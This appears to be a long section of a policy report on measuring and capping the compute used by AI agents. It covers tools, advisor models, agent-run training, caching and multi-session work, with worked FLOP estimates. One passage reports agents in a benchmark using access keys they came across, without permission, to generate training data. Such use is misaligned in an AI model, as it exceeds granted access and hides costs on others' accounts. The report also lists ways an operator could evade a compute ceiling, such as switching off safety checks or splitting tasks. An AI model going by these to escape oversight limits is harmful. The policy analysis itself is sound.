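A call tree contains only model calls, but the tools those calls request may also use a lot of compute. The tools in the leap-year job use very few FLOP. Other agents run simulations or train new models, and their tools can use far more compute than the model that called them.

### Five kinds of outside work

| Work the agent starts | Can FLOP express it? | Who sees it | Effect of including it |
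|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Poorly, because most of it is looking things up in an index | The search company | Very small |
| Code in a sandbox (an isolated environment) | Partly, because ordinary programs do few floating-point operations | Whoever runs the sandbox, often the user | Usually very small |
| Scientific simulation | Yes | The owner of the machine | Can exceed the agent's own total |
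| Call to another AI model | Yes, from its tokens and parameters | The company that runs it | Anything from very small to most of the total |
| Training run | Yes, from the training tokens and parameters | The owner of the chips | Can be most of the total |

One processor core can do at most about 10^11 FLOP per second, so a ten-second test run on one core adds no more than 10^12 FLOP, or half a percent of one model call in the leap-year job. Sandboxes mainly use other resources. *AgentCgroup* (2026) found that in 144 coding tasks, memory, not processor time, limited how many agents could share a machine. *PeakBench* (2026) describes each tool by its use of processor, memory, graphics processor, network and disk. Only the processor and graphics processor figures could be converted to FLOP, even roughly.

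A simulation that sustains 10^13 FLOP per second for an hour uses 3.6 × 10^16 FLOP, as much as 18 leap-year jobs. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* estimates that sandboxes with graphics processors made up over 99% of the cost of a request to one automated research agent.

The computing behind a web search is hard to assign to one task, even if someone measures it. One application in that study made 373,678 web searches in a day. About 27% of the distinct queries appeared in more than one session, and these accounted for 67% of all searches. A search company that stores its results would compute them once and reuse them, so the same query could add computing to one user's task and almost none to the next. The results enter the agent's history as fresh tokens, so the count of model computing already includes reading them.

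### The narrow rule and the wide rule

A narrow rule counts only the computing used to run AI models, including any that the agent calls as tools, while a wide rule counts all the computing the agent causes.

The narrow rule is much easier to apply because it needs only token counts and parameter counts, which the companies running the models have. It also exempts ordinary computing, such as a weather simulation, which is no more dangerous when an agent starts it than when a scientist does. A broader rule that counts "everything the agent causes" has no obvious stopping point. If an agent saves a code change, that may start automated tests on a hundred machines, and later the program runs on every customer's computer.

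The case for the wide rule is that tools are part of what makes an agent capable. Ansari argues that a modest model can become a powerful agent once it has tools and memory, so capability lies as much in the surrounding software as in the model. If an agent wrote a short program to try billions of passwords, the narrow rule would count only the tokens used to write it. The narrow rule would also give operators with a tight limit a reason to move work out of the model and into conventional software.

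The wide rule needs a unit that covers all this work. FLOP is a poor measure of searches and file operations, but energy would cover everything. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured a server running a coding agent and found that its graphics processors used only 56% of the energy. While tools ran, the graphics processors' power fell from about 800 to 150 watts, but the main processors stayed active.

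Most of the other 44% probably wasn't tool work, though, because the share outside the graphics processors was still 41% when the same server solved mathematics problems. That share included fans and power conversion losses. Energy also depends on how busy the server is. The coding agent, running alone, used 63 times as much energy per output token as the server did when handling 16 chat requests a second. A limit in joules would therefore be stricter for an agent on a quiet server than on a busy one.

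### An agent that consults a second model

Anthropic's *Advisor tool* lets a cheaper model, the executor, consult a stronger one during a task. The executor only signals a request for advice. Anthropic's server then passes the whole transcript to the advisor, which reasons about the problem and returns a plan. This all happens within one request from the customer.

Suppose gpt-oss-120b, with its 5.1 billion active parameters, does the leap-year job in a similar arrangement and consults the 100-billion-parameter model once. The advisor can't reuse what the executor has cached, because stored results work only for the model that produced them. It has to process all 120,000 tokens of history and might write 1,600 more, which is typical for Anthropic's advisors:

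- Executor, nine calls: 2 × 5.1 × 10^9 × 9,801 ≈ 1.0 × 10^14 FLOP
- Advisor, one call: 2 × 10^11 × 121,600 ≈ 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP

The advisor does more than 99% of the computing. Both the narrow and the wide rule would count it, but a limit on "the agent's model" would not. The job would then appear to use a twentieth of a 2 × 10^15 ceiling, when it had used twelve times that ceiling. So a narrow rule should refer to any AI model that works on the task.

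Getting the right total from existing counters takes some care. Anthropic lists the advisor's tokens separately and leaves them out of the request's headline totals because it bills them at a different rate. They also don't count toward the executor's task budget.

Subagents can cause a similar gap. Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, studied ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code. The main log recorded only the last internal call of each subagent, so it understated their tokens by a factor of ten. Correcting this raised the workload's estimated energy by only about 5%, because the subagents did a small part of the work.

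If another company runs the second model, the first provider may see only a tool with a name like "review_plan". The other company would then have to report the compute, as with subagents that cross company boundaries.

A narrow rule would also include many small models that worry nobody. One application in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* coordinates specialised models ranging from 16.8 to 6,032 billion FLOP. If those figures are for a single run, even the largest uses about 3% of the compute of one call in the leap-year job. Exempting small models would reduce record-keeping somewhat, but the exemption should cap their combined compute, since an agent can call them thousands of times.

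### An agent that trains a model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a small untuned model, one H100 graphics processor and ten hours to maximize the model's score on one benchmark. In a published example, Claude Opus 4.5 trained the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to write short Python programs. The agent's first training run timed out after nearly six hours, 38% of the way through two passes over 203,000 examples. It then trained on 20,000 examples, fixed a fault in the test software, and finished with two passes over 30,000 examples. The score rose from 0% to 37.3%.

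Altogether the model processed about 234,000 examples. Assume 500 tokens for each. The agent used a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest fixed, which takes about four FLOP per parameter per token instead of the usual six. If each of the agent's 104 turns was one model call of the usual size, the totals are:

- The agent's own calls: 104 × 2.2 × 10^14 ≈ 2.3 × 10^16 FLOP
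- Training: 234,000 × 500 × 4 × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 1.9 × 10^18 FLOP

Training used about 80 times as much compute as the agent's own calls, but it would have cost only five to six times as much. The model calls cost $4.62, and the graphics processor would have cost $23 to $28 at the hourly prices that Rank and colleagues quote.

The wide rule counts this training, but the narrow rule counts it only if "computing of AI models" is explicitly defined to include training them. A definition limited to inference would leave out nearly 99% of the total here.

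Training thresholds would not catch it either. One of the treaty proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sets a separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. The agent's training used about 1/50,000 of that.

A good reason to include training in a limit on small models with heavy inference is that an agent can use training to get a better result on its task. In March 2026, the best agent in Rank and colleagues' tests averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' tuned versions of the same models. But on the narrow skill of calling functions correctly, one agent brought Gemma 3 to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's version. Agents have probably improved since then. In *TrainExplorer* (November 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.5% with one of the four models, compared with 44.8% for the official version of that model.

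The agent's provider sees the training command and whatever the program prints, while the owner of the graphics processor sees how long it was busy. Neither has the FLOP total, although the agent's harness could estimate it from the model's size and the number of training tokens. Rank and colleagues report that agents sometimes came across access keys for other AI services and used them, without permission, to generate training data. This computing is harder to find because the calls would appear on the key owner's account.

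Given both examples, a narrow rule that covers every AI model and any training the agent launches seems the best choice for a ceiling. It would miss the password program and the long simulation, but an operator could record large non-AI jobs on a separate line of the log, in chip-hours, so that a regulator could see them without adding them to a FLOP total.

### Model calls the user never sees

Harnesses also make model calls that the user did not request. Claude Code, for instance, summarises old conversations in the background so that users can resume them. Anthropic says this background work typically costs less than $0.04 per session.

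*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, published in August 2026, measured these calls over 24 hours in three deployed applications: a coding agent (35,037 sessions), a question-answering agent that searches the web (141,376 sessions), and an office assistant similar to OpenClaw (2,386 sessions). The housekeeping figures come from the coding agent.

Compaction was the largest item. It happened 3,170 times, and each time the model read an average of 176,000 tokens and wrote a summary averaging 5,000. For a model the size of the leap-year model, one compaction would take about 1.0 × 10^15 FLOP if the whole history was still cached, which is half as much as the leap-year job. If the cache had expired, it would take 3.6 × 10^16 FLOP, or 18 times as much as the job.

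The other housekeeping tasks, such as safety checks on the agent's actions and detection of agents stuck in a loop, added only 2,684 calls and about 6.5 million tokens, or fewer than 200 tokens per session.

That may understate safety checks elsewhere, because this agent made only one such call for every 13 sessions. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's auto mode uses AI classifiers in place of a person's approval. One layer checks what the agent reads, and another checks what it does. The mode is now standard on most subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Each check processes the proposed action and part of the conversation. Reading files, or editing them in the working folder, needs no check.

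Until 19 September 2026, these checks counted toward the user's tokens. An update then moved them to the provider's servers and ended the charge, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026). The checks still take compute, but a limit based on users' token counts would have stopped including it, and so would have allowed more compute in total.

Compaction should count toward the limit, because the agent continues its work from the summary. The case for exempting safety checks is stronger. If they counted, an operator near the limit could free up compute by switching them off, and the European Commission already excludes safety evaluations from training compute. The exemption should cover only calls that return a verdict and perhaps a short reason. Otherwise an operator could exempt a second model's advice by labeling it a safety check.

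### Why time is a poor substitute

Searches, test runs and model calls can all be measured in elapsed time, but much of that time is spent waiting, as under the clock rule. In the August production records, the median coding session spent only 20% of its lifetime running models and tools, and 70% of sessions were active for less than half of theirs. Most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes, though some lasted overnight. The sandbox stayed reserved throughout, so a wide rule that counted reserved machine time would mostly count idle time.

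Pauses can add some computing indirectly. This deployment deleted a cached history after five minutes without use, so the next call had to process the history again. That happened at least once in 59% of sessions.

Time and compute are only weakly related, even within tool calls. In the coding records of Zhu and colleagues, calls longer than a minute made up 4% of tool calls but 85% of tool time. The figures were 4.9% and 92% for Claude Code, and 3.1% and 61% for Codex. A limit on tool time would therefore depend mostly on a few slow calls.

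Some of those slow calls do almost no computing. Claude Code's slower tools include "Agent", which starts a subagent, and "AskUserQuestion", which waits for a person. Both can take minutes, but only "Agent" uses a model in that time. In Codex, 315 of the 418 hours of timed tool use went to a tool that mostly waits for an earlier command to finish, and that command could be a long calculation or a slow download. About 78 of the 418 hours fell outside the tools' own running time, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that part of this was spent waiting for approval.

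The same work can also take longer on a shared machine. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* reports that an installation task run in eight sandboxes at once took 54 seconds on average when each sandbox had its own processor cores, and 66 seconds when the sandboxes shared the same total number of cores.

Model calls also involve computing that the 2N count leaves out. Before a model can process text, ordinary processors have to split it into tokens, including the part that is already cached. Chung, Jia and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* that this step took up to about 80% of the time before the first output token when there were long cached histories and many simultaneous requests.

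For ordinary software, processor time is a better measure than elapsed time because it excludes waiting. *AgentLens* (2026) divided processor time by elapsed time during tool calls and got about 1.3 for two agent frameworks, so more than one core was busy on average. During a ten-minute wait for a user's answer, the ratio would be close to zero.

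## Cached context and results carried over from earlier work

A long wait can greatly increase the compute used by the next model call, because the cached history may have expired. Anyone drafting a compute limit therefore needs a rule for cached tokens. Plans, summaries and answers that an agent reuses from earlier work raise a similar problem.

### Why agents depend on caching

As a language model processes a token, each attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the query with the keys of earlier tokens to calculate a weight for each token, then uses these weights to add up the tokens' values. Later tokens don't change earlier keys and values, so the provider can store them in a "KV cache" and reuse them. This saves computing but takes a lot of memory. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* puts the cache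 for an 8,000-token history at more than 8 gigabytes, for a model with 64 layers and a width of 8,192 (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token).

Agents depend on cached context because they send their whole history with every call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that Codex does this partly to keep each call self-contained, which suits customers who don't let OpenAI store their data. Caching makes the model's total work grow roughly in proportion to the number of calls instead of roughly with its square. In the coding records in *DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent made 157 calls on average, with a mean history of 32,700 tokens and only 429 new tokens per call. An average run would therefore process about 5.1 million input tokens without a cache and about 67,000 with one.

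The provider can reuse the stored part only if the new input matches it exactly from the beginning. Even changing the list of tools partway through breaks the match. Bolin describes a bug that made Codex list the same tools in an inconsistent order, which caused the model to reprocess old text.

### Counting cached tokens or leaving them out

A fresh-token rule excludes cached tokens. The leap-year job's total of 2.0 × 10^15 FLOP follows this rule. An all-token rule counts all the input and output tokens of every call, as if none had been cached.

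*TraceLab* provides the token counts needed to compare the two rules. Zhu and colleagues collected 4,265 sessions from their own daily work with Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. The 43 developers' agents used more than 20 model versions and made 357,161 model calls and 432,510 tool calls. The public data set omits the messages and tool outputs but keeps the token counts and times, so an auditor could apply either rule without seeing what anyone wrote. Its main weakness is that developers elsewhere may work differently.

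Claude Code and Codex report tokens differently, so Zhu and colleagues convert both logs to the same three counts. Prefix tokens are the input tokens that came from the cache. Append tokens are the rest of the input, which includes both new text and old text that the model had to process again after the provider deleted the cached version. Output tokens include the model's reasoning.

The records contain 52.56 billion prefix tokens, 2.34 billion append tokens and 0.19 billion output tokens. The cache therefore supplied 95.7% of input tokens. The fresh-token rule would count 2.5 billion tokens and the all-token rule 55.1 billion, about 22 times as many.

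For the median call, with 119,000 prefix, 875 append and 214 output tokens, the difference between the two rules is about 110-fold. The difference is smaller for the records as a whole because they include rare calls in which the model processes much more text. Calls that append at least 10,000 tokens account for more than 70% of all append tokens. A drafter who used the median call to convert a ceiling from one rule to the other would set it about five times too high or too low for total use.

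### The cost of attention

Both counts so far leave out attention, which makes cached tokens less than free. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling*, give the compute for one token as:

FLOP per token ≈ 2N + 4 × T × L × d

T is the number of tokens in the history at that point, L is the number of layers, and d is the combined size of a layer's attention heads, which each make their own comparison. In a standard design, d equals the model's width. The factor of four counts a multiplication and an addition to compare the query with each key, and the same two operations to add in each value. Erdil (2025) uses the same term in *Inference economics of language models*.

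A model with 80 layers and a width of 10,240 has about 100 billion parameters in a common design, which fits the leap-year model. With standard dense attention, in which every token attends to all earlier ones, the two parts for each fresh token are:

- Parameters: 2 × 10^11 FLOP
- Attention: 4 × 119,000 × 80 × 10,240 ≈ 3.9 × 10^11 FLOP

Under the all-token rule, attention adds less per token, because a token near the start of the history has few earlier tokens to attend to. The average token has about half the final history behind it. For the median call, this narrows the gap:

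| Rule | Tokens counted | FLOP without attention | FLOP with attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh tokens only | 1,089 | 2.2 × 10^14 | 6.4 × 10^14 |
| All tokens as if new | 120,089 | 2.4 × 10^16 | 4.8 × 10^16 |
| Ratio | 110 | 110 | 74 |

The nine-call job takes 5.8 × 10^15 FLOP with attention included. A statute has to specify which counting method applies, because a ceiling of 2 × 10^15 FLOP would stop the agent on its fourth call if attention is included but allow all nine calls under the 2N rule.

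One could also count each cached token as a fraction of a fresh one. In the median call, attention to the history is about 1.8% of 2N per cached token. Prices are a poor guide to this fraction because a discount can change for commercial reasons alone. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists cached input at 10% of the normal input price for Claude Fable 5 and 2.5% for Fable 5.1.

Newer attention designs reduce the extra compute that a long history requires, though by different amounts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models that merge groups of earlier tokens into single entries. In some layers, each new token attends to only some of these entries. With a million tokens of history, the larger model needs 27% as much compute per token as its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, even though it has more active parameters. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), lengthening the history from 4,000 to a million tokens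 raises the compute for each written token by only a quarter, whereas it would raise it about 16-fold in the 80-layer example.

Chen and colleagues found that, for a history of 128,000 tokens, a somewhat larger model with fewer attention heads could match the Llama 3 design's performance with less than half the compute and memory, although they tested only models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. But saving memory doesn't always save compute. According to Erdil, DeepSeek-V3 stores keys and values in a compressed form, which shrinks the cache but quadruples the attention arithmetic when the model generates text.

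Even the 2N part is no longer a single number. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* uses 8 billion active parameters for each input token and 16 billion for each output token. Using the larger figure for both would overstate the fresh compute of the median call by about two thirds. A regulator could have providers declare the compute per input token and per output token at several history lengths, instead of writing a formula into law. This would cover any design, and providers wouldn't have to publish their models' layers and widths.

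### The same work with a different count

Suppose two developers ask for the leap-year fix at the same point in identical sessions, but one goes to lunch before typing the request. If the cache expires in the meantime, that developer's first call has to process the whole history. By the 2N rule, that call takes 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP and the whole job takes 2.6 × 10^16, about 13 times the other developer's total. Only the delayed job exceeds the ceiling, even though both agents do the same work.

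This happens often in real use. In Zhu and colleagues' records, poor cache reuse began to appear after pauses of more than five minutes, and after an hour almost every call missed the cache. The cache supplied 97.5% of the input for calls that followed a tool result, but 84.4% for calls that followed a user's message. They estimate that up to 46% of all append tokens would have come from the cache if caches had survived users' pauses.

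Anthropic caches the history for five minutes by default, or for an hour at a higher price, and each use renews the period. The period starts when a call begins, so under the default, a user who receives a response after four minutes has about one minute left before the cache expires. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a harness could refresh the cache during long pauses. Each refresh would add very little to the count under the fresh-token rule, but under the all-token rule, refreshing every four minutes during an hour-long break would add about 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP, more than the whole job would add under that rule.

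The count can also depend on other users' traffic. In *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, Huang and Liu (2026) ran 12 pairs of tests in which the same agent sessions arrived at a server at the same times, but one run in each pair also received five minutes of extra traffic. In 9 pairs, only the run with extra traffic collapsed. Its share of cached input fell from about 95% to 10–12% and was still that low when the test ended more than an hour later. The extra sessions had pushed other sessions' histories out of the cache. The server then had to process those histories again, which slowed it down and left still more sessions competing for the same memory.

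If the cached share of input falls from 95% to 10%, the same requests need 18 times as many fresh input tokens, assuming histories of equal length. A user would have no warning and could do nothing about it. This could also happen on cloud services, since AWS's *Prompt caching for faster model inference* says that a request eligible for caching isn't guaranteed to find its text in the cache.

Providers' storage methods make a smaller difference. Zhu and colleagues infer from token counts that Claude models and GPT-5.5 usually reprocess their previous output as input to the next call, whereas GPT-5.4 mostly reuses the processing from when it wrote the text. If the 875 append tokens in the median call include 214 tokens of earlier output, reusing the processing of those 214 would cut the fresh count by about a fifth.

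The all-token rule avoids these differences because the count depends only on the text of each call, and an auditor wouldn't have to trust a provider's figures for what came from the cache. But most of the computing the rule counts never takes place, and the rule penalises agents for working in small steps. If the leap-year agent sent its eight tool requests in four batches, it would make five calls instead of nine, and its all-token count would fall from 2.2 × 10^17 to 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP, with almost no change in the work.

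The all-token rule would also reward early compaction. Zhu and colleagues identify a compaction when the history is near its peak length for the session, drops by at least 64,000 tokens, and regrows only slowly. By this test, 9.7% of sessions had at least one compaction, and those sessions averaged 3.7. Compactions were more common in Codex, which has a shorter maximum history, than in Claude Code (18.4% of sessions against 4.5%). About 86% occurred while the agent was working through tool results, so users may not have noticed them. If an agent replaced 119,000 tokens with 10,000, each later call would add about a tenth as much to the total counted against the limit, and within two calls the agent would have avoided more tokens than the compaction used. An operator close to a limit could therefore shorten the history earlier than necessary, and the agent might lose details it still needed.

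A better rule for most task limits would count each token once, when it first enters the history or when the model writes it. The count would then not depend on user breaks, server load or storage methods. An auditor can calculate the new input from existing logs by taking the growth in input length from one call to the next and subtracting the previous output. In *TraceLab*, excluding each session's first call, 19% of append tokens were new in this sense. Counting just those and the output would reduce the fresh-token total to about a quarter of its size. A regulator interested in energy use or demand for chips should still count the repeated processing, because the hardware still performs it.

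### Notes, summaries and stored answers

A saved plan, unlike a cache, lasts indefinitely. Suppose an agent uses 300 calls of the usual size, or 6.5 × 10^16 FLOP, to plan an update to a company's software, and saves the plan as a 5,000-token note. Another agent can read the note using about 1.0 × 10^15 FLOP, about 1/65 of the compute used to make the plan.

Whether the planning should count again depends on the purpose of the limit. If the limit is meant to address unsupervised work, counting only the compute used to read the plan makes sense when a person has reviewed the plan in between. If it is meant to address small models that use heavy inference, the earlier planning contributes to the quality of the later result, and leaving it out would let an operator divide one large task into a series of small ones, each starting from the previous one's notes.

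Summaries cause no difficulty within a task if the compute count continues through compaction. A summary carried into a new task raises the same question as a saved plan, and an auditor may not be able to read it. Bolin explains that OpenAI's compaction service returns an encrypted item that preserves the model's "latent understanding of the original conversation". The harness would have to attach an identifier to link that item to the compute used to produce it.

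In the extreme case, a service could save its answer to a common question and send it to later customers without calling a model. If the answer took 2.0 × 10^15 FLOP to produce, the first customer's task would have that total and every later customer's would have zero. This is harmless for a question about leap years. But if the stored answer explains how to make a weapon, a compute limit can affect only the work that first produced it, and stopping later copies would require a rule about what the service may send out.

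### Counting the whole causal history

A proposal for training runs would count earlier work much more broadly. It would include all the computation in a run's causal history, meaning everything that helped produce its inputs. That covers the training of any base model the developer builds on, the models that generated training data, and the inputs to those models. Inspectors would oversee runs above one threshold while they were in progress, and the rules would forbid runs above a higher threshold by default.

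The count is this broad because a developer could otherwise do most of the computing in an earlier model and train a new one on its outputs. The tracing stops at September 2021. A developer wouldn't have to look further back if everything in the run started as random numbers or as data that provably existed before then.

The proposal also gives lower-precision arithmetic less weight, counting a 4-bit multiplication as 58% of a 16-bit one. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* uses 25% in its comparison of models. Any law that counts FLOP on modern chips would have to specify one conversion.

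The causal-history rule, applied literally to an agent's task, would count the compute used to train the model. If training took 10^25 FLOP, the leap-year job would add one part in five billion to that total, which every other task on the same model shares. No ceiling could separate small tasks from large ones, so a version of the rule for inference would have to exclude training.

Even then, the rule can count the same compute more than once. If ten agents each update one program from the saved plan, each task's total includes the full 6.5 × 10^16 FLOP used for planning. Adding up the ten tasks would give 6.5 × 10^17 FLOP for planning that happened once. As with a subagent that serves two lead agents, counting the full amount is reasonable for each task's ceiling but wrong for an estimate of total use.

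The same work can count twice within one task. Suppose an agent reads the plan and a test report that another agent based on the plan. If each file carries only a FLOP total, adding the totals counts the planning twice. The harness could avoid this by storing a list of every model call behind each file, so that an auditor could count each call once. But an agent could easily lose the list by copying a paragraph into a new file, and nobody could reconstruct it from the text.

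Without a cut-off, the inherited total also never falls. If an agent reads yesterday's notes every morning, does 10^17 FLOP of work and writes new notes, its causal history passes 10^18 FLOP on the eleventh day, although it does no more work that day than on the first. A 2021 cut-off makes some sense for training data, because language models wrote little of the text from before then, but no calendar date would separate the notes that matter to a task from those that don't.

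Purpose is a more useful test of which earlier work should count. The compute used to write a note could count toward a later task if the same principal's agents wrote it for the same goal within a fixed recent period. For any other saved material, only the tokens needed to read it would count. An operator could still keep planning compute out of the count by doing the planning early and waiting for the period to end, but this would delay the task, and a plan for attacking a particular piece of software may be out of date by then.

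## Agents that run for days or resume across sessions

Some agents work on one goal for weeks, and others repeat the same small job every day indefinitely. If a limit counts compute from a trigger until the agent stops, this work produces either many small totals or one total that is never final. A drafter therefore needs a rule for adding up compute over time.

### How an agent outlasts a session

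A model retains nothing between calls, so an agent can resume later only if something outside the model has stored the information it needs. The simplest store is a file. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets Claude create and update files that persist between sessions, and an agent in a new session can read them and continue the work.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that keeps each session's log outside the harness. If the harness crashes, a new one fetches the log by its identifier and resumes from the last event. A compute count kept in that log would survive the crash, whereas a counter inside the harness would reset to zero.

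Other agents restart on a timer. According to Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Code Desktop*, each scheduled run, such as a daily code review, starts a new session by default. Anthropic says the cloud version has no approval prompts during a run, so nobody has to be present.

In a handover, the harness clears the history and starts a fresh agent with a structured note about the state of the work and the next steps. Anthropic needed handovers for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up tasks too early as its history neared the maximum length. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did this, so the handovers became unnecessary. The same job could take several sessions on Sonnet 4.5 and only one on Opus 4.5. A per-session limit would then allow the older model several times as much compute for that job.

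### Two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions

Anthropic combined several of these methods when it built a C compiler with a team of agents. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes running 16 agents in an endless loop for two weeks. Whenever an agent finished a piece of work, the loop started a new Claude Code session in a fresh container. The new agent read the progress files from earlier sessions, chose a problem and claimed it by writing a small text file, so that the other agents would work on something else. Its instructions were to keep going until the compiler was perfect.

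The project used 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens. Carlini doesn't give the cached share, but there were about 14 input tokens for every output token. In the records of Zhu and colleagues, the ratio is about 12 without cached input and 290 with it, so most of the 2 billion tokens were probably fresh. If they all were, and the model had 100 billion active parameters, the totals would be:

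- Whole project: 2 × 10^11 × 2.14 × 10^9 ≈ 4.3 × 10^20 FLOP
- Average day: ≈ 3.1 × 10^19 FLOP
- Average session: ≈ 2.1 × 10^17 FLOP

The output alone would take 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP, even if nearly all the input was cached. On the higher estimate, the project used about ten times as much compute as the 950-agent enzyme search.

If the limit were 10^18 FLOP and the count restarted with each session, the average session would use about a fifth of the limit, while the project as a whole used more than 400 times the limit. Carlini's harness started fresh sessions because that is a practical way to keep agents working, not to get around a limit.

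### How long agents run unattended

Most agents still stop within minutes. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.5 million sessions of developers using the coding agent GitHub Copilot in their editors during one week in June 2026. The median turn lasted 63 seconds, close to the 45 seconds Anthropic measured in Claude Code. The mean was about six and a half minutes, slightly above the 90th percentile, so a small share of very long turns takes up most of the time. Half of the sessions ended within 4.2 minutes, while one in ten lasted about three hours or more, including the user's pauses.

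The figures are much higher if they cover all of a person's agents over a day. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) measured how long OpenAI employees ran the company's Codex agent. On 11 June 2026, the median employee's agents ran for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the recent average was about 71 hours a day, equivalent to about three agents running around the clock. That average had grown by nearly 88% since 7 April.

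Johnston and colleagues found much shorter running times among customers than among OpenAI's staff, who have no usage limits. They left out pauses of more than 30 minutes and runs that weren't interactive, such as those started by a batch script, so their totals may miss many scheduled agents that run unattended.

### How many sessions a code change takes

GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, also offers a Copilot agent that runs on GitHub's servers. A developer gives the agent a task, and it proposes a code change, which GitHub calls a pull request. Later comments can prompt the agent to work on the same change again.

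*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa et al., 2026) collects 363,624 tasks and 635,886 sessions from public projects on this platform, or about 1.75 sessions per task. The Copilot agent ran nearly all of them between May 2025 and September 2026. Each session is one run of the agent in a fresh sandbox, so it is closer to an agent episode than to a stored conversation.

| What started the session | Share of sessions |
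|---|---|
| A comment or review on an existing change | 42.3% |
| A typed prompt | 19.2% |
| An assigned issue (a written report of a fault or request) | 18.0% |
| Another program, a chat or a connected service such as Slack | 10.8% |
| A request for a code review, or for fixes after one | 7.2% |
| A failed automated workflow, such as a test run | 1.9% |
| An alert or a rare trigger, such as a schedule | 0.4% |

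About half of the sessions therefore began on an existing change. Most of the code review sessions come from two weeks in late 2025, when GitHub recorded 35,080 review requests as sessions. Richards and colleagues think GitHub did this only briefly. A legal limit that relied on a company's own definition of a session could change whenever the company changed its logging.

*Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at 7,581 changes that the agent made between August and November 2025. In 58% of them, no developer asked for further work, so the change took one session. The others had a median of two human interventions, or three sessions, and a maximum of 25 interventions. Adding up all the interventions gives a mean of 2.2 sessions per change. This is higher than in *AgentLogs*, perhaps because the study covered only changes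 that began with an assigned issue, in more popular projects.

The agent's median working time was 19.2 minutes per change. In changes where developers intervened, the median first session had 38 steps and the median change had 72. If each step was one model call of the usual size, the median first session used about 8.3 × 10^15 FLOP and the median change about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP. The median first session would therefore fall under a ceiling of 10^16 FLOP, while the median change would exceed it.

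Even a total for each change can leave out work done before a restart. One developer intervened nine times on Copilot's change, closed it without accepting it and assigned the same issue to Copilot again. The developer accepted the second change after six more interventions. The issue took 17 sessions in all, but neither change took more than ten.

### Four ways to add up compute over time

A running total can cover the compute used since someone set the goal, within a rolling window, since a person last reviewed the work, or for one principal or project. The table applies these rules to three cases, with a ceiling of 10^18 FLOP in each. The assistant does one job a day, each the same size as the leap-year job. In the restarted job, an agent uses 6 × 10^17 FLOP on Monday, the user discards the result, and the agent uses the same amount again when the user repeats the request on Wednesday.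 For comparison, the top row counts each session separately.

| Rule | Daily assistant | Compiler project | Restarted job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | Never exceeds the ceiling | Not at the average session size | Never |
| Total since the goal was set | On day 511 | Within the first hour | On Wednesday, if the request counts as the old goal |
| Rolling 24-hour window | Never | Within the first hour | Never |
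| Total since the last review | Never, if someone reviews its work at least once a year | Within the first hour, unless someone reviews the work sooner | Never, if discarding the result counts as a review |
| Total per project over 30 days | Never | Within the first hour | On Wednesday |

Counting all compute since the goal was set works well for a project that has an end. The total covers all of the compiler's sessions, however often the harness starts a fresh one. But an agent with a standing job will eventually exceed any ceiling. If it uses d FLOP a day, it passes a ceiling of L FLOP after L ÷ d days. The leap-year job, run once a day, uses about 3.9 × 10^16 FLOP in twenty days and passes 10^18 on its 511th run. Raising the ceiling to 10^19 would only delay this until the fourteenth year. The job from earlier that runs every 5.5 minutes would reach 10^18 within ten days.

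Many standing agents are harmless. When Anthropic had Claude rate the actions of its customers' agents from 1 to 10, routine checks on the health of computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy but 1.1 for risk. A compute count that never resets would flag these agents because of their age, even if their work had not changed.

With a rolling window, old compute drops out of the total. The 20 daily runs total at most 2.0 × 10^15 FLOP in any 24 hours if they stay a full day apart. If one started an hour early, the window would briefly contain two runs, or 3.9 × 10^15 FLOP, so a ceiling needs some room for irregular schedules.

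The drawback is that a rolling window limits how fast a project uses compute but not how much it uses in total. At its average rate, the compiler project would use up a daily allowance of 10^18 FLOP in about 47 minutes and then have to wait until the next day, but it could still finish in 428 days without breaking the rule. The rule also misses the restarted job because its two runs are two days apart, though a restart on the same day would exceed the ceiling.

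Adding a longer window helps. The job that runs every 5.5 minutes uses about 3.4 × 10^18 FLOP in 30 days, so a drafter might keep the daily ceiling and add a ceiling of 5 × 10^18 FLOP for any 30-day period. The two standing agents would stay below both ceilings, but a project the size of the compiler would take about seven years.

A total that resets at each review suits a limit on unsupervised work, but someone has to define what counts as a review. Sohail and colleagues read 36 interventions closely. In three, the developer only asked the agent to update its copy of the code, and in another, the developer asked it to try again after an error. A developer could make any of these requests without looking at the agent's work.

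The developer's decision to accept or reject a change, which GitHub records, is a more convincing event, but it is still weak evidence of review. Among the accepted changes without an intervention, 46% had no comment or further edit by a developer, so the record doesn't show whether anyone had read them. A reset could require the reviewer to state what they checked, though reviewers would probably reuse the same statement each time.

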